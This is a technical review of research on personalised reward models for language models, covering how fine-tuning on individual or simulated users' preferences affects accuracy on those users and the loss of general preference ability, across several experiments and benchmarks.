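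*GRAM* also suggests that pre-training helps more when its data resembles the final task, though even unrelated data helped. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained models on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries after pre-training them on different sets of 100,000 unlabelled pairs. Accuracy was 74.7% when those pairs were all summaries, 71.6% when they were general and included some summaries, and 67.4% when they included none. Without pre-training it was 56.5%. Like Askell and colleagues, they tested the adapted models only on the new task.

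Other teams have enlarged or replaced the supply of labelled preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs by combining human checks with labels from language models, and repeatedly searched for pairs that the current reward model judged badly. *WildReward* (2026) used the feedback that users give during ordinary conversations instead of annotated pairs. Its models, with four and eight billion weights, outperformed some reward models with 70 billion, and the larger model did consistently better than the smaller one. These gains were on shared benchmarks, which do not measure how well a model fits a particular person.

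*PerSPL* (2026) uses a few labelled comparisons to identify a user's preferences, and its reward model then scores unlabelled pairs from a large collection of answers shared across users. Subtracting each pair's average score makes scores from different prompts easier to compare. The method fits a separate conversion from scores to preference probabilities for each user, so the same answer can get different labels for different people. The model then trains on both the real and the generated labels, and the process repeats. This produces many more training examples for each user. However, the generated labels come from the model's own estimates, so they could reinforce any distortion the first few comparisons have already caused in its general judgement.

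## A three-stage experiment with four kinds of reader

Cheng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, studied how a reward model could learn a customised preference while keeping its general preference ability. They tested adapted reward models on the old preferences as well as the new one, which most studies of preference model pre-training had not done. They varied the base model, the amount of general data, and the strength and timing of an imitation loss.

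### The Domain-Specific Preference data

Collecting preferences from many different people is expensive, so the team simulated four kinds of reader. They took 13,000 prompts from the 52,000 used to train Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford University. ChatGPT answered each prompt four times, once each as an experienced researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. Its instructions described how each character speaks (the manager, for example, was to be decisive and passionate) and gave three sample lines. The original Alpaca answer, which came from OpenAI's older GPT-3, was the fifth, "normal" answer.

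The team assumed that each kind of reader prefers the answer in the matching voice, so an academic reader prefers the researcher's answer to the other four. This gives four preference pairs per prompt, or 52,000 for each role. The team kept 5% of the data for testing, about 650 prompts and 2,600 pairs per role.

No human reader judged any of these answers, and some of the labels are close to arbitrary. Given a prompt for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love", the researcher wrote about exploring new places with friends, and the manager about spending time with family and close friends. An academic has no obvious reason to prefer the researcher's sentence. Other prompts separate the roles better. In an analogy about relationships, the talk-show host compared them to a rollercoaster, the poet to a garden, and the researcher and manager both to a plant.

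### The three stages

The first stage is ordinary language-model training. For this stage, the team used two existing models, LLaMA 7B and Alpaca 7B. Alpaca is LLaMA further trained on 52,000 answers from GPT-3.

In the general stage, the team added a scoring head and trained the model on fewer than 200,000 preference pairs, compared with the millions used in preference model pre-training. The smaller version of this stage used only Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with 46,000 pairs about helpfulness and 45,000 about harmlessness. The larger version added WebGPT, which has 19,600 pairs of answers scored by people, and GPT-4-LLM, which has answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the older model OPT-IML, all scored by GPT-4.

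The personal stage continued training on each role's pairs separately, producing one reward model per role. It used none of the general data, which rules out replay. Cheng and colleagues point out that this matches cases where privacy rules keep the general data from whoever does the personal training.

Both stages used the Bradley–Terry loss, one pass over the data and, according to the paper, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The team measured preference accuracy on the role's own test pairs and on test pairs from all the general datasets. They combined the helpfulness and harmlessness accuracies by taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

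The paper presents most of its results on general ability as curves over training, but its appendix lists every model's final accuracy. The table averages these figures over the four roles. The numbers on either side of an arrow are the percentage accuracy before and after the personal stage.

| Training | Helpful and Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM | Role's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Helpful and Harmless data only | 71.1 → 69.7 | 64.0 → 58.2 | 91.3 → 89.0 | 80.4 |
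| LLaMA, Helpful and Harmless data only | 72.8 → 72.0 | 64.0 → 60.7 | 90.8 → 85.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA, all general data | 72.9 → 72.4 | 71.3 → 68.0 | 96.8 → 96.5 | 82.2 |
| As row 2, imitation loss in general stage, μ = 0.1 | 72.2 → 71.8 | 59.3 → 58.5 | 87.7 → 77.6 | 82.0 |
| As row 2, imitation loss in general stage, μ = 1 | 71.5 → 70.7 | 57.8 → 57.2 | 90.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 |
| As row 2, imitation loss in personal stage, μ = 0.1 | 72.8 → 72.1 | 64.0 → 60.7 | 90.8 → 84.6 | 82.9 |
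| As row 2, imitation loss in personal stage, μ = 1 | 72.8 → 72.4 | 64.0 → 61.6 | 90.8 → 84.8 | 78.9 |

Reward forgetting appears in every row, although much of it is mild. In the second row, the baseline, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on the kind of data used in the general stage, and by 3.3 and 5.4 points on the two datasets the model had never trained on. A retention test that resembles the general training data can therefore understate the loss.

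### Choosing the base model

Alpaca lost 1.4 points on the Helpful and Harmless tests, nearly twice as much as LLaMA, although its extra training might have been expected to help it judge answers to instructions, as a reward model must. The curves also show it losing general accuracy faster for all four roles, and it learned the roles less well. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to GPT-3's answers, making new preferences harder to learn.

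Alpaca did have two advantages over LLaMA. It lost 2.3 points on GPT-4-LLM while LLaMA lost 5.4, probably because GPT-4-LLM uses the same prompts as Alpaca's training data. Alpaca was also clearly more accurate early in the general stage on the two datasets that neither model had seen, which could matter to someone with only a few hundred comparisons.

Later work suggests that the problem was Alpaca rather than instruction tuning in general. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same preference data. The plain version scored 72.9 on RewardBench, and one fine-tuned on example answers scored 84.2. Further alignment training lowered the score to 81.6 after direct preference optimisation and 80.2 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

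Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also found in *RewardBench 2* that every instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B they tried made a better reward model than the base model did. Neither team fine-tuned its reward models on a narrow preference, so a reward model that starts out better might still lose its general preference ability faster.

### More general data

Skipping the general stage lowered LLaMA's average accuracy on the roles' own pairs from 83.07% to 77.89%. Accuracy fell most for the academic role, by 7.1 points, and fell by 3.0 points for the talk-show host. Alpaca's average fell by only 2.4 points. General training therefore helped the model learn the roles, as well as giving it general judgement to retain.

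Without that stage, the LLaMA models trained on the four roles averaged 54% on helpfulness and 49% on harmlessness, close to chance. Learning to recognise a poet's or manager's answer taught them almost nothing about whether an answer was useful or safe. Any general judgement in a personalised model trained this way must come from an earlier stage.

Using all the general data instead of only the Helpful and Harmless pairs lowered the score on the roles by 0.9 points, to 82.16%. Most of that loss came from the manager's role, which fell from 78.16% to 76.00%, while the academic role improved slightly. But the fall on the Helpful and Harmless tests shrank from 0.8 points to 0.5, and the fall on GPT-4-LLM almost disappeared. The curves show the same advantage on the Helpful and Harmless tests for every role.

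The benefit did not extend to WebGPT, where accuracy fell by 3.3 points with either amount of general data, even though the larger set included WebGPT pairs. The model trained on the larger set finished with higher accuracy there because it had started higher.

Reward models also learn different things from different general datasets. Alpaca trained only on GPT-4-LLM reached 96.7% on that dataset's test pairs but 43.5% on the harmlessness pairs, which is worse than guessing. A reward model trained on a large set of quality ratings may therefore judge safety poorly. This supports choosing general data for variety as well as size.

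### Where to put the imitation loss

Askell and colleagues had combined the ranking loss with an imitation loss in their general stage. Cheng and colleagues tried the same combination in the general stage and, separately, in the personal stage, where the model learned to predict the words of the role's preferred answers. They used weights of 0.1 and 1 for the imitation loss.

Adding the imitation loss to the general stage produced a weaker reward model even before personal training. With μ = 1, accuracy at that point was 1.3 points lower on the Helpful and Harmless tests and 6.3 points lower on WebGPT. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless judged from the curves that the imitation loss helped to preserve general ability, since accuracy on the Helpful and Harmless tests fell less from its starting level. The final figures support this only for μ = 0.1, where accuracy fell by 0.4 points, compared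 with 0.8 without the imitation loss. With μ = 1, it fell by at least as much as without it.

On GPT-4-LLM, the imitation loss made forgetting much worse. The personal stage lowered accuracy by 5.4 points without it, about 10 points with μ = 0.1 and about 18 with μ = 1. The Helpful and Harmless data consist of conversations, and Cheng and colleagues think learning to predict them may have pulled the model away from the style of GPT-4-LLM. When the general stage included all the datasets, adding the imitation loss hardly affected general accuracy, but the paper does not report a personal stage for that model.

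The trade-off was clearer in the personal stage. With μ = 1, the fall on the Helpful and Harmless tests was half as large, but accuracy on the roles dropped from 83.07% to 78.94%, losing most of what the general stage had contributed. With μ = 0.1, accuracy on the roles was 82.90%, which is 0.17 points below 83.07%. That difference is about four test pairs per role, and the paper gives no error ranges, so it could easily be chance.

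Cheng and colleagues judged this last setting the best because it barely reduced performance on the roles and, according to the curves, preserved significantly more of the model's general ability. By the end of training, however, little of that advantage remained. Average accuracy on the Helpful and Harmless tests was 72.1% with the imitation loss and 72.0% without it. With the loss, accuracy was slightly higher for the host and the poet, slightly lower for the researcher and the manager, and 0.8 points lower on GPT-4-LLM.

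Most of the benefit in the curves must therefore have come earlier in training. That could still be useful, because a model personalised on a small dataset would stop training after far fewer steps. But the experiment gives no reason to expect the imitation loss to protect a model through long personalisation. Adding more general data had a more lasting effect.

### A fifth role with much greater damage

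The appendix also covers models trained to prefer the original Alpaca answers, which the main comparison leaves out. These models forgot far more than the others. After a general stage on the Helpful and Harmless data, the personal stage cut LLaMA's accuracy on GPT-4-LLM from 90.8% to 33.1% and on WebGPT from 64.0% to 39.0%. Both results are well below the 50% that guessing would give. The combined Helpful and Harmless score showed little of this loss, falling only from 72.8% to 70.7%.

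The model had more likely learned to favour brevity or the style of older models than to prefer plain answers over theatrical ones. A preference for plain answers would not explain why it usually chose the answer GPT-4 had rated lower, because none of the answers in GPT-4-LLM came from ChatGPT playing a poet or a talk-show host. Alpaca's description of the US economic system, for example, is 67 words long, and the talk-show host's is about twice that. A reward model that learned to prefer the shorter answer would often reject GPT-4's detailed ones.

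This role gives the clearest comparison of the remedies because there was so much general accuracy to preserve. With all the general data, accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell only to 78.5%, although accuracy on WebGPT still fell from 71.3% to 43.9%. Adding the imitation loss to the personal stage made accuracy on GPT-4-LLM worse, at 30.1% with μ = 0.1 and 23.7% with μ = 1. Here the loss trained the network to reproduce the Alpaca answers, which may have strengthened its existing preference for them.

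The four main roles probably caused less damage because their preferences had little to do with quality. ChatGPT wrote all of their answers, and a reader who likes a poetic voice can still prefer a correct poem to an incorrect one. Preferring an older model's answers conflicts more directly with general judgements of quality. A real person might have both kinds of preference.

### Voice, content and the amount of data

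The roles in the data often differ mainly in voice, unlike the person's preferences in the film-seminar example, which differ in content. The poet begins an answer about climate change by saying that a poet is speaking, and the host begins one about economics with "Well folks". A reward model could choose correctly by recognising these phrases, without learning what an academic or a manager wants to know.

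The four ChatGPT voices give answers of similar length, averaging from 137 to 145 words, so length is not the main clue for telling them apart. *BAPO* (2024), which uses the same data to train language models directly, also notes that lengths are fairly consistent across the roles. But the answers differ in how easy they are to read. On the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier text, the researcher's answers scored 51, the manager's 53, the poet's 61 and the host's 65.

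The accuracies are consistent with the models relying on voice. Accuracy was 88% for the host and 85% for the poet, whose voices are distinctive, but only 81% for the researcher and 78% for the manager, whose answers resemble each other. LLaMA reached 85% for the host even without a general stage. Pairs written in the same voice but with different content would test whether the models had learned anything beyond voice.

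The amount of data is also unrealistic for one person. Each role had about 49,400 training pairs, more than half the 91,000 in the smaller general stage. The academic's preferences were unusually consistent, since the same instruction produced every preferred answer. The experiment is therefore closer to adapting a model to a profession with plenty of data than to fitting one user. A smaller dataset might cause less forgetting because training would end sooner, or it might cause more because accidental patterns would have greater influence. Cheng and colleagues did not vary the size of the personal dataset.

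The learning rate may be another reason that most of the losses were small. The paper gives 10⁻⁶ for both stages, but the training command in the team's public code, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, sets it to 10⁻⁷ for the personal stage. The command also makes each batch four times as large as in the general stage, so it makes fewer updates. If the team used these settings in the experiments, the personal stage changed the weights much less than the paper implies.

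The experiment used only one family of models, since Alpaca is a version of LLaMA, and all the models had seven billion weights. The team did not try a second pass over the data. Malik and colleagues later found that a second pass can sometimes help, and eight of their 18 best models were trained with two. In the personal stage, a second pass might fit the model better to the role, but it would also give the model more time to lose its general preference ability.

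### The Helpful and Harmless data as a measure of retention

The combined score hid a difference between helpfulness and harmlessness. For LLaMA with the smaller general stage, average accuracy on helpfulness fell from 73.0% to 71.3%, while accuracy on harmlessness stayed at about 72.5%. The harmlessness pairs do not measure safety very well, so the stable accuracy does not show that the models could still reliably tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

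Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to provoke a language model into harmful replies, then marked the more harmful of two responses. The other counted as preferred, however bad it was. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined a random tenth of these 42,000 preferred conversations. Only 11.8% contained an acceptable reply, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the model failed to give a useful answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were still harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

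A reward model can therefore score well on these pairs by preferring a garbled reply to a harmful one, even if it can't tell a good refusal from a useless one. The scores can show whether the model's ranking of such pairs has changed, but they are weak evidence of whether the ranking was good.

GPT-4-LLM has different weaknesses as a retention test. It uses the same 52,000 prompts that Cheng and colleagues drew theirs from, so about a quarter of the test prompts may also have appeared in the personal stage. Its comparisons are also easy. After training only on WebGPT, Alpaca reached 81% on them but scored close to chance on the Helpful and Harmless tests.

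*RewardBench 2* tests more of the abilities that a personalised reward model could lose. It has 1,865 prompts, divided among factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. In most of these areas, the model must pick the one good response among four, so random guessing would score 25%. Most of the prompts come from people's real conversations with AI models and had not appeared in earlier tests.

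The questions with several correct answers are especially relevant to personalisation because they allow for taste while still testing correctness. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. To pass, the reward model has to score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and it does best when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than any gap among the right ones. A personalised model can therefore score one correct colour above the others and still pass.

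### Later uses of the data

Several later studies use the prompts or roles without repeating the retention experiment. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, took 100 of the prompts and generated 20 new candidate answers to each. Their method finds the best candidate for a user from that user's choices between a few pairs. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) turns the role descriptions into principles that guide a language model while it writes.

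The closest follow-up is *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba, and simulated 500 users with 20 preference pairs each. The researcher's answers were preferred by 60% of users, the manager's by 25%, and the poet's, the host's and the original Alpaca answers by 5% each. All users shared one reward model, whose input included a learned code for the user and examples of the user's past choices.

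Without the user information, an ordinary reward model reached 78.8% accuracy for the two majority roles but only 31.5% for the minority roles. Adding the information raised the minority's accuracy to 69.7% and barely changed the majority's, at 78.4%. Zhao and colleagues then continued training on the 75 minority users alone, who had supplied only about 1,500 pairs. Accuracy for those users rose to 82.7%, but accuracy for the majority fell to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

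This collapse is much larger than most of the losses in the 2023 experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. The minority and majority roles disagree about which answer to choose, whereas a reader who likes poetry can still judge helpfulness just as well. Still, the model in *PAFO* had information about which user it was scoring for, so it could in principle have satisfied both groups. The training settings may also have contributed to the collapse. Zhao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and high learning rates can increase forgetting with this method.

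To keep both abilities, Zhao and colleagues trained a specialist reward model for each group and then combined them in a single model. For each pair, the combined model learned from the original choice and from the gap between the two scores that the specialist for that user's group gave. It reached 74.5% for the minority and 78.7% for the majority. The minority gained less than under its own specialist, but the majority did not do worse as a result.

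Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the specialists' score gaps with further training to imitate the preferred responses. On the role data, this lowered accuracy slightly, to 67.4% for the minority and 77.8% for the majority. On a second dataset, whose users were random mixtures of ten existing reward models, imitation raised the minority's accuracy from 70.3% to 73.7%, but matching the score gaps raised it to 75.0%. Unlike imitation, the score gaps include how strongly each group prefers one response to the other.

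All of these users were simulated. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most evaluations in the field likewise rely on fixed rules or on language models that simulate users. As an alternative, it points to the PRISM dataset, which has ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries over 8,011 live conversations.

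## What personalised models lose and what general models miss

Cheng and colleagues gave each role its own reward model, which is only one way to personalise. Dong and colleagues compared eight approaches on the same data, then tested some of the models on shared judgements such as safety and reasoning. Two of the eight do not personalise. One is an existing reward model with no further training, and the other is a pooled model, fine-tuned on everyone's choices without information about who made them.

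### Three datasets and how much their users disagree

The P-Soups data come from *Personalized Soups* (2023), which trained language models on conflicting preferences and merged their weights to suit a particular user. Each simulated user in the data wants one of two opposite options for expertise, amount of information and style. In Reddit TL;DR, human annotators compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues kept the five most active annotators. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users.

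| | P-Soups | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Pairs on which any user disagrees with the others | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Range of users' agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

Reaching the 30% threshold takes two dissenters in a group of five annotators and three in PersonalLLM's group of eight. This helps explain why PersonalLLM has more pairs with some disagreement than TL;DR but fewer with strong disagreement. The near-total disagreement in P-Soups comes from its design, and real users would agree far more often.

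Dong and colleagues also define the room for personalisation as the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of a user's own choices. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the pooled model's accuracy of 49% on P-Soups and 74% on PersonalLLM leaves 51 and 26 points of room. The consistency of the TL;DR annotators is unknown, so their room for personalisation is uncertain.

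### From separate models to shared ones

The two simplest personalised methods are a separate model for each user and a shared model with a user identifier in front of the prompt.

Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proposed a shared model that learns a vector for each user and combines two losses:

loss = −α log P(y+ over y− | x, u) − (1 − α) log P(y+ over y− | x, u₀)

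Here u is the user who made the choice and u₀ is a generic user, the same for everyone. The α term fits the individual, and the generic term fits what the users have in common. If two users make opposite choices between the same two answers, the generic term pushes the answers towards equal scores, while the α term can push a different answer higher for each user. But both terms use the same preference pairs, so the generic term doesn't directly protect judgements that those pairs don't cover.

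Variational preference learning replaces the identifier with a code inferred from the user's past choices. An encoder network uses those choices to produce a range of plausible codes, and a decoder network scores each response using a code from that range. Training favours codes that help predict the user's choices but penalises them for departing from a standard distribution. Users who make similar choices should therefore receive similar codes, so the model can apply what it learns from one user to another.

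Group preference optimisation leaves the language model unchanged and uses it only to turn text into vectors. A separate six-layer network reads the vectors for a few of the user's judged examples and predicts the user's preferences on new ones. Training on many users teaches the network to infer preferences from a few examples, an approach called meta-learning. A new user supplies examples but requires no new weights. Among more recent few-example methods, Cai and colleagues learn a starting point that is easy to adapt, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) trains the reward model further at the time of use.

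The remaining method retrieves the user's three most relevant past choices and shows them to a language model, which then predicts the new choice.

### Which methods learned the users' preferences

The table gives average preference accuracy in per cent, with the number of training pairs above each column.

| Method | P-Soups, 1,000 | P-Soups, 50,000 | TL;DR, 35,000 | PersonalLLM, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
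| Existing reward model | 51 | 51 | 65 | 62 |
| Pooled model | 50 | 49 | 64 | 74 |
| Retrieved examples | 50 | 48 | 49 | 51 |
| User identifier | 51 | 50 | 61 | 72 |
| Separate models | 74 | 80 | 62 | 86 |
| Variational preference learning | 57 | 62 | 64 | 74 |
| Group preference optimisation | 49 | 51 | 59 | 81 |
| Personalised loss | 55 | 86 | 68 | 88 |

The model with the personalised loss did best on all three datasets when it had the most data. On P-Soups it beat separate models by 6 points and the user-identifier model by 36, the largest difference that Dong and colleagues highlight. With only 1,000 pairs, however, it was 19 points behind separate models, because learning from other users helps only once the model has learned to distinguish them.

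On TL;DR, personalisation made little difference. The existing reward model scored 65% without training on any of these summaries, and only the personalised loss improved on that. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would score between 81% and 87%, depending on the annotator. The main difficulty was therefore predicting what most annotators preferred, rather than how individual annotators differed from the majority.

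A model can become more accurate on a user's pairs without learning anything about that user. On PersonalLLM, pooled training alone raised accuracy from 62% to 74%, and separate models added another 12 points. For a stricter comparison, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* also scores each user's pairs with preferences fitted to a different, randomly chosen user, and counts only the accuracy above that level as a gain from personalisation.

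Average accuracy also hides how well a method works for users with minority preferences. For the PersonalLLM user who mostly disagrees with the majority, the pooled model was right 35% of the time, about as often as a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be. A separate model reached 71%. The personalised loss reached only 57%, although it was the most accurate method for six of the other seven users. Group preference optimisation did best for the minority user, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two others.

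Variational preference learning had the same accuracy as the pooled model to two decimal places for all eight users. Either it made no use of the user codes or the published table contains an error, so these figures are weak evidence against the method.

### New users with 30 to 300 comparisons

The main comparison used far more data than most people would provide. For a more realistic test, Dong and colleagues gave the models 30, 100 or 300 pairs from new PersonalLLM users.

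Fine-tuning the pooled model for one pass over the new user's pairs made it slightly worse at predicting that user. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 71%, 73% and 72%, so the original was the better choice even for someone who didn't care about general judgement. The model of the most similar existing user was 73% to 75% accurate.

Group preference optimisation reached 83% accuracy with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, matching separate models trained on the full dataset. It can infer a new user's preferences quickly when they resemble those seen in training. But it stayed at chance on P-Soups regardless of the amount of data, so the result may not extend to users who disagree more sharply.

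### The personalisation tax

Dong and colleagues measured the loss of general preference ability with RewardBench, which reports accuracy separately for safety, reasoning, ordinary chat and harder chat questions. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The second column gives accuracy on the users' own pairs.

| Fine-tuning | Users' pairs | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Harder chat |
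|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups, separate models | 51 → 66 | 92 → 82 | 84 → 77 | 96 → 76 | 60 → 58 |
| P-Soups, pooled model | 51 → 49 | 92 → 70 | 84 → 58 | 96 → 65 | 60 → 49 |
| P-Soups, user identifier | 51 → 50 | 92 → 70 | 84 → 54 | 96 → 74 | 60 → 39 |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 62 → 77 | 92 → 88 | 84 → 83 | 96 → 94 | 60 → 55 |
| PersonalLLM, pooled model | 62 → 73 | 92 → 83 | 84 → 75 | 96 → 91 | 60 → 47 |
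| TL;DR, separate models | 65 → 65 | 92 → 93 | 84 → 84 | 96 → 97 | 60 → 62 |
| TL;DR, pooled model | 65 → 63 | 92 → 87 | 84 → 83 | 96 → 95 | 60 → 58 |

The paper's text describes this as a test of separate models and reports a decline of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues' abstract for the November 2025 conference version still refers to "safety misalignment" of up to 20%. But the separate models' scores fell by at most 10 points in safety and 7 in reasoning, both on P-Soups. They fell by 20 points in chat, where a preference for shorter or simpler answers could legitimately change the ranking. The safety falls of more than 20 points were in the pooled and user-identifier models.

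The pooled model, which isn't personalised, lost more general ability than the separate models did on all three datasets. On P-Soups it predicted its users' choices only 49% of the time, so it learned nothing useful about them. Its 22-point fall in safety therefore can't be explained by users whose preferences differ from general ones, and is almost certainly damage. A likely cause is that users with opposite preferences gave the model contradictory labels, which kept changing its weights without teaching it a consistent preference. The personalisation tax may thus be a more general effect of fine-tuning on narrow or conflicting data, and separating the users reduced it here.

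These results are not enough to rank the eight methods by how well they preserve general judgement, because the paper gives no RewardBench scores for variational preference learning, group preference optimisation or the personalised loss. Its summary table nevertheless marks all three as losing general preference ability. Group preference optimisation leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it cannot damage the model, but its separate network learns only from the personal datasets and could still judge safety badly.

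Dong and colleagues link the size of the tax to the room for personalisation. The results on the three datasets fit this, with the largest losses on P-Soups and almost none for separate models on TL;DR. But the datasets also differ in their texts and in who supplied the labels. Strong disagreement was more common on TL;DR than on PersonalLLM (27% compared with 16%), yet of these two datasets, separate models showed a tax only on PersonalLLM.

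Disagreement between users also can't directly affect a model that trains on one person's choices. A more plausible cause is how far that person's preferences differ from what the reward model has already learned. The existing model predicted P-Soups choices no better than chance, so training had to change it a lot, as in the scrambled-ranking experiment of Askell and colleagues. On TL;DR, separate models gained no accuracy on the users' pairs, so they may have forgotten nothing because they learned very little.

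The training settings may matter too. Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the rate in the three-stage experiment, although low-rank adaptation normally uses higher rates than full fine-tuning. The separate models in the RewardBench test were 66% accurate for the P-Soups users, compared with 80% for those in the main comparison. The paper doesn't show whether a closer fit to these users would have caused a larger loss of general preference ability.

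### A personal test for general reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models trained on general preferences could predict what a particular person wants. Ma's team tried to make both answers in each pair good, so that they would differ only in how well they met that person's needs. Tests such as RewardBench often pair a good answer with one from a weaker model.

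They took 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society from LaMP-QA, a dataset that also includes each user's earlier questions. Every question comes from a different user and has about five rubric aspects, which are points the user wants the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them.

Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote those that drew criticism. On the personal rubric, the chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 across the three subjects, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The annotators applied each user's rubric, so these ratings confirm that the chosen answers follow it but not that the user would have preferred them.

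Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate judge, at 72% on arts and 76% on both lifestyle and society. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. InternLM2 7B, a much smaller open reward model, scored between 66% and 75%.

### Why general judges get about three-quarters right

None of these judges were given any information about the user. Ma and colleagues withheld the users' histories by default because most reward models are not trained to use them, and adding the raw history lowered accuracy. The 76% therefore measures how often a judge prefers the answer written for a particular user when it is given only the question and the answers.

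Personal and general preferences often coincide. In one workplace question, the user's rubric included communication with a supervisor. The chosen answer encouraged a constructive conversation, while the rejected one discussed technical details. A judge could prefer the chosen answer simply because it is good advice in general.

The chosen answers were also somewhat better in general quality than the rejected ones. Their average helpfulness was between 4.89 and 4.97, compared with between 4.30 and 4.55 for the rejected answers. They also scored higher on factual accuracy and relevance, though by smaller margins. A general reward model could therefore pick the right answer in some pairs because that answer was better overall.

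Style may also help. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as articles and prepositions. Without any information about the content, it identified the chosen answer with 61% to 65% accuracy, clearly better than chance. The researchers argue, however, that style cannot explain the reward models' results, and rewording all the answers changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

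When Gemini-3-Flash received the rubric, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, so the preferences are clear when stated explicitly. But this is a generous upper limit, because the same model had written the answers from the same rubric. A user's history shows these preferences much less directly. The team trained another model to infer the rubric from the history. Giving the inferred rubric to the reward models reversed the drop in accuracy caused by the raw history, and often raised accuracy above the level without any history.

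Ordinary reward models can struggle even when the preference is explicit. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) created 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in qualities such as formality, conciseness and technical detail. Each response is the right choice for one version of the prompt. For example, a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits one version, while a casual explanation suits another that mentions a safety workshop for teenagers.

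Judging general quality helps little on this test. A reward model that always ranked the four responses in the same order would be right on 50% of pairs and pick the best response 25% of the time. The best results among 24 reward models were 70% on pairs and 49% on picking the best response. General models therefore miss some personal preferences because they lack information about the person, and miss others because they don't use the information they have.

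### Larger models are not reliably better

Model size predicted accuracy poorly in Ma and colleagues' results. InternLM2 scored 56% on society questions with 1.8 billion parameters, 75% with 7 billion and 67% with 20 billion. Skywork's reward model scored 71% on lifestyle questions with 1 billion parameters and 67% with 8 billion. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could explain some of the smaller reversals, but not InternLM2's drop from 75% to 67%.

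Fine-tuned models showed a similar pattern. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 71% on lifestyle questions, while one based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 58%. Adding the user's profile lowered the smaller model's score to 69% and raised the larger one's to 60%.

Personalised methods had no general advantage over the ready-made reward models. On the eight-billion-parameter base model, variational preference learning scored between 58% and 67% without profiles, and group preference optimisation between 59% and 68%. The test was difficult for both methods because they normally learn from several choices by the same person. Each user here has only one question, so the team had to adapt the methods to use written profiles instead.

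*PersonaFeedback* (2025) found an advantage for larger language models on 8,298 human-annotated cases, although reward models still had difficulty. The models it tested received an explicit description of the user. Larger models may be better at using such a description but have little advantage without one.

### Accuracy and the answers users receive

A reward model's accuracy on personal pairs only roughly predicts the quality of the answers it selects. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) criticises the common assumption that a better personalised reward model leads to a better policy. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each reward model chose the best of 16 answers to every question, and another language model judged the chosen answers against the user's rubric.

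InternLM2 7B was the most accurate reward model and led to the best answers, but InternLM2 1.8B, the least accurate, led to the second best. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the selected answers was 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.37 when the team trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The new benchmark did better than two earlier personalised tests, whose correlations were at most 0.14. All these correlations are uncertain because they come from only six models.

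Reinforcement learning with two of the six reward models made the policy worse at meeting users' needs. The team had set the Kullback–Leibler penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to its original behaviour. That setting makes the test harsher than most developers would choose, but the result shows that a reward model can rank about two-thirds of personal pairs correctly and still be a poor training signal.

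### Scoring the same model on both kinds of preference

A reward model can be accurate in general and still be unable to predict an individual's preferences. The reward model that Dong and colleagues started with did well on most of RewardBench but no better than chance on P-Soups. The separate models improved on P-Soups but did worse on safety, which testing on P-Soups alone would have missed.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tested the same judges on Ma's personalisation benchmark and on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model notices subtle errors and resists the influence of style. Nemotron-70B, a large reward model, scored 85.2% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on Ma's benchmark. A judge with eight billion weights that writes a list of criteria for each set of answers did worse on RM-Bench (69.8%) but better on Ma's benchmark (73.3%).

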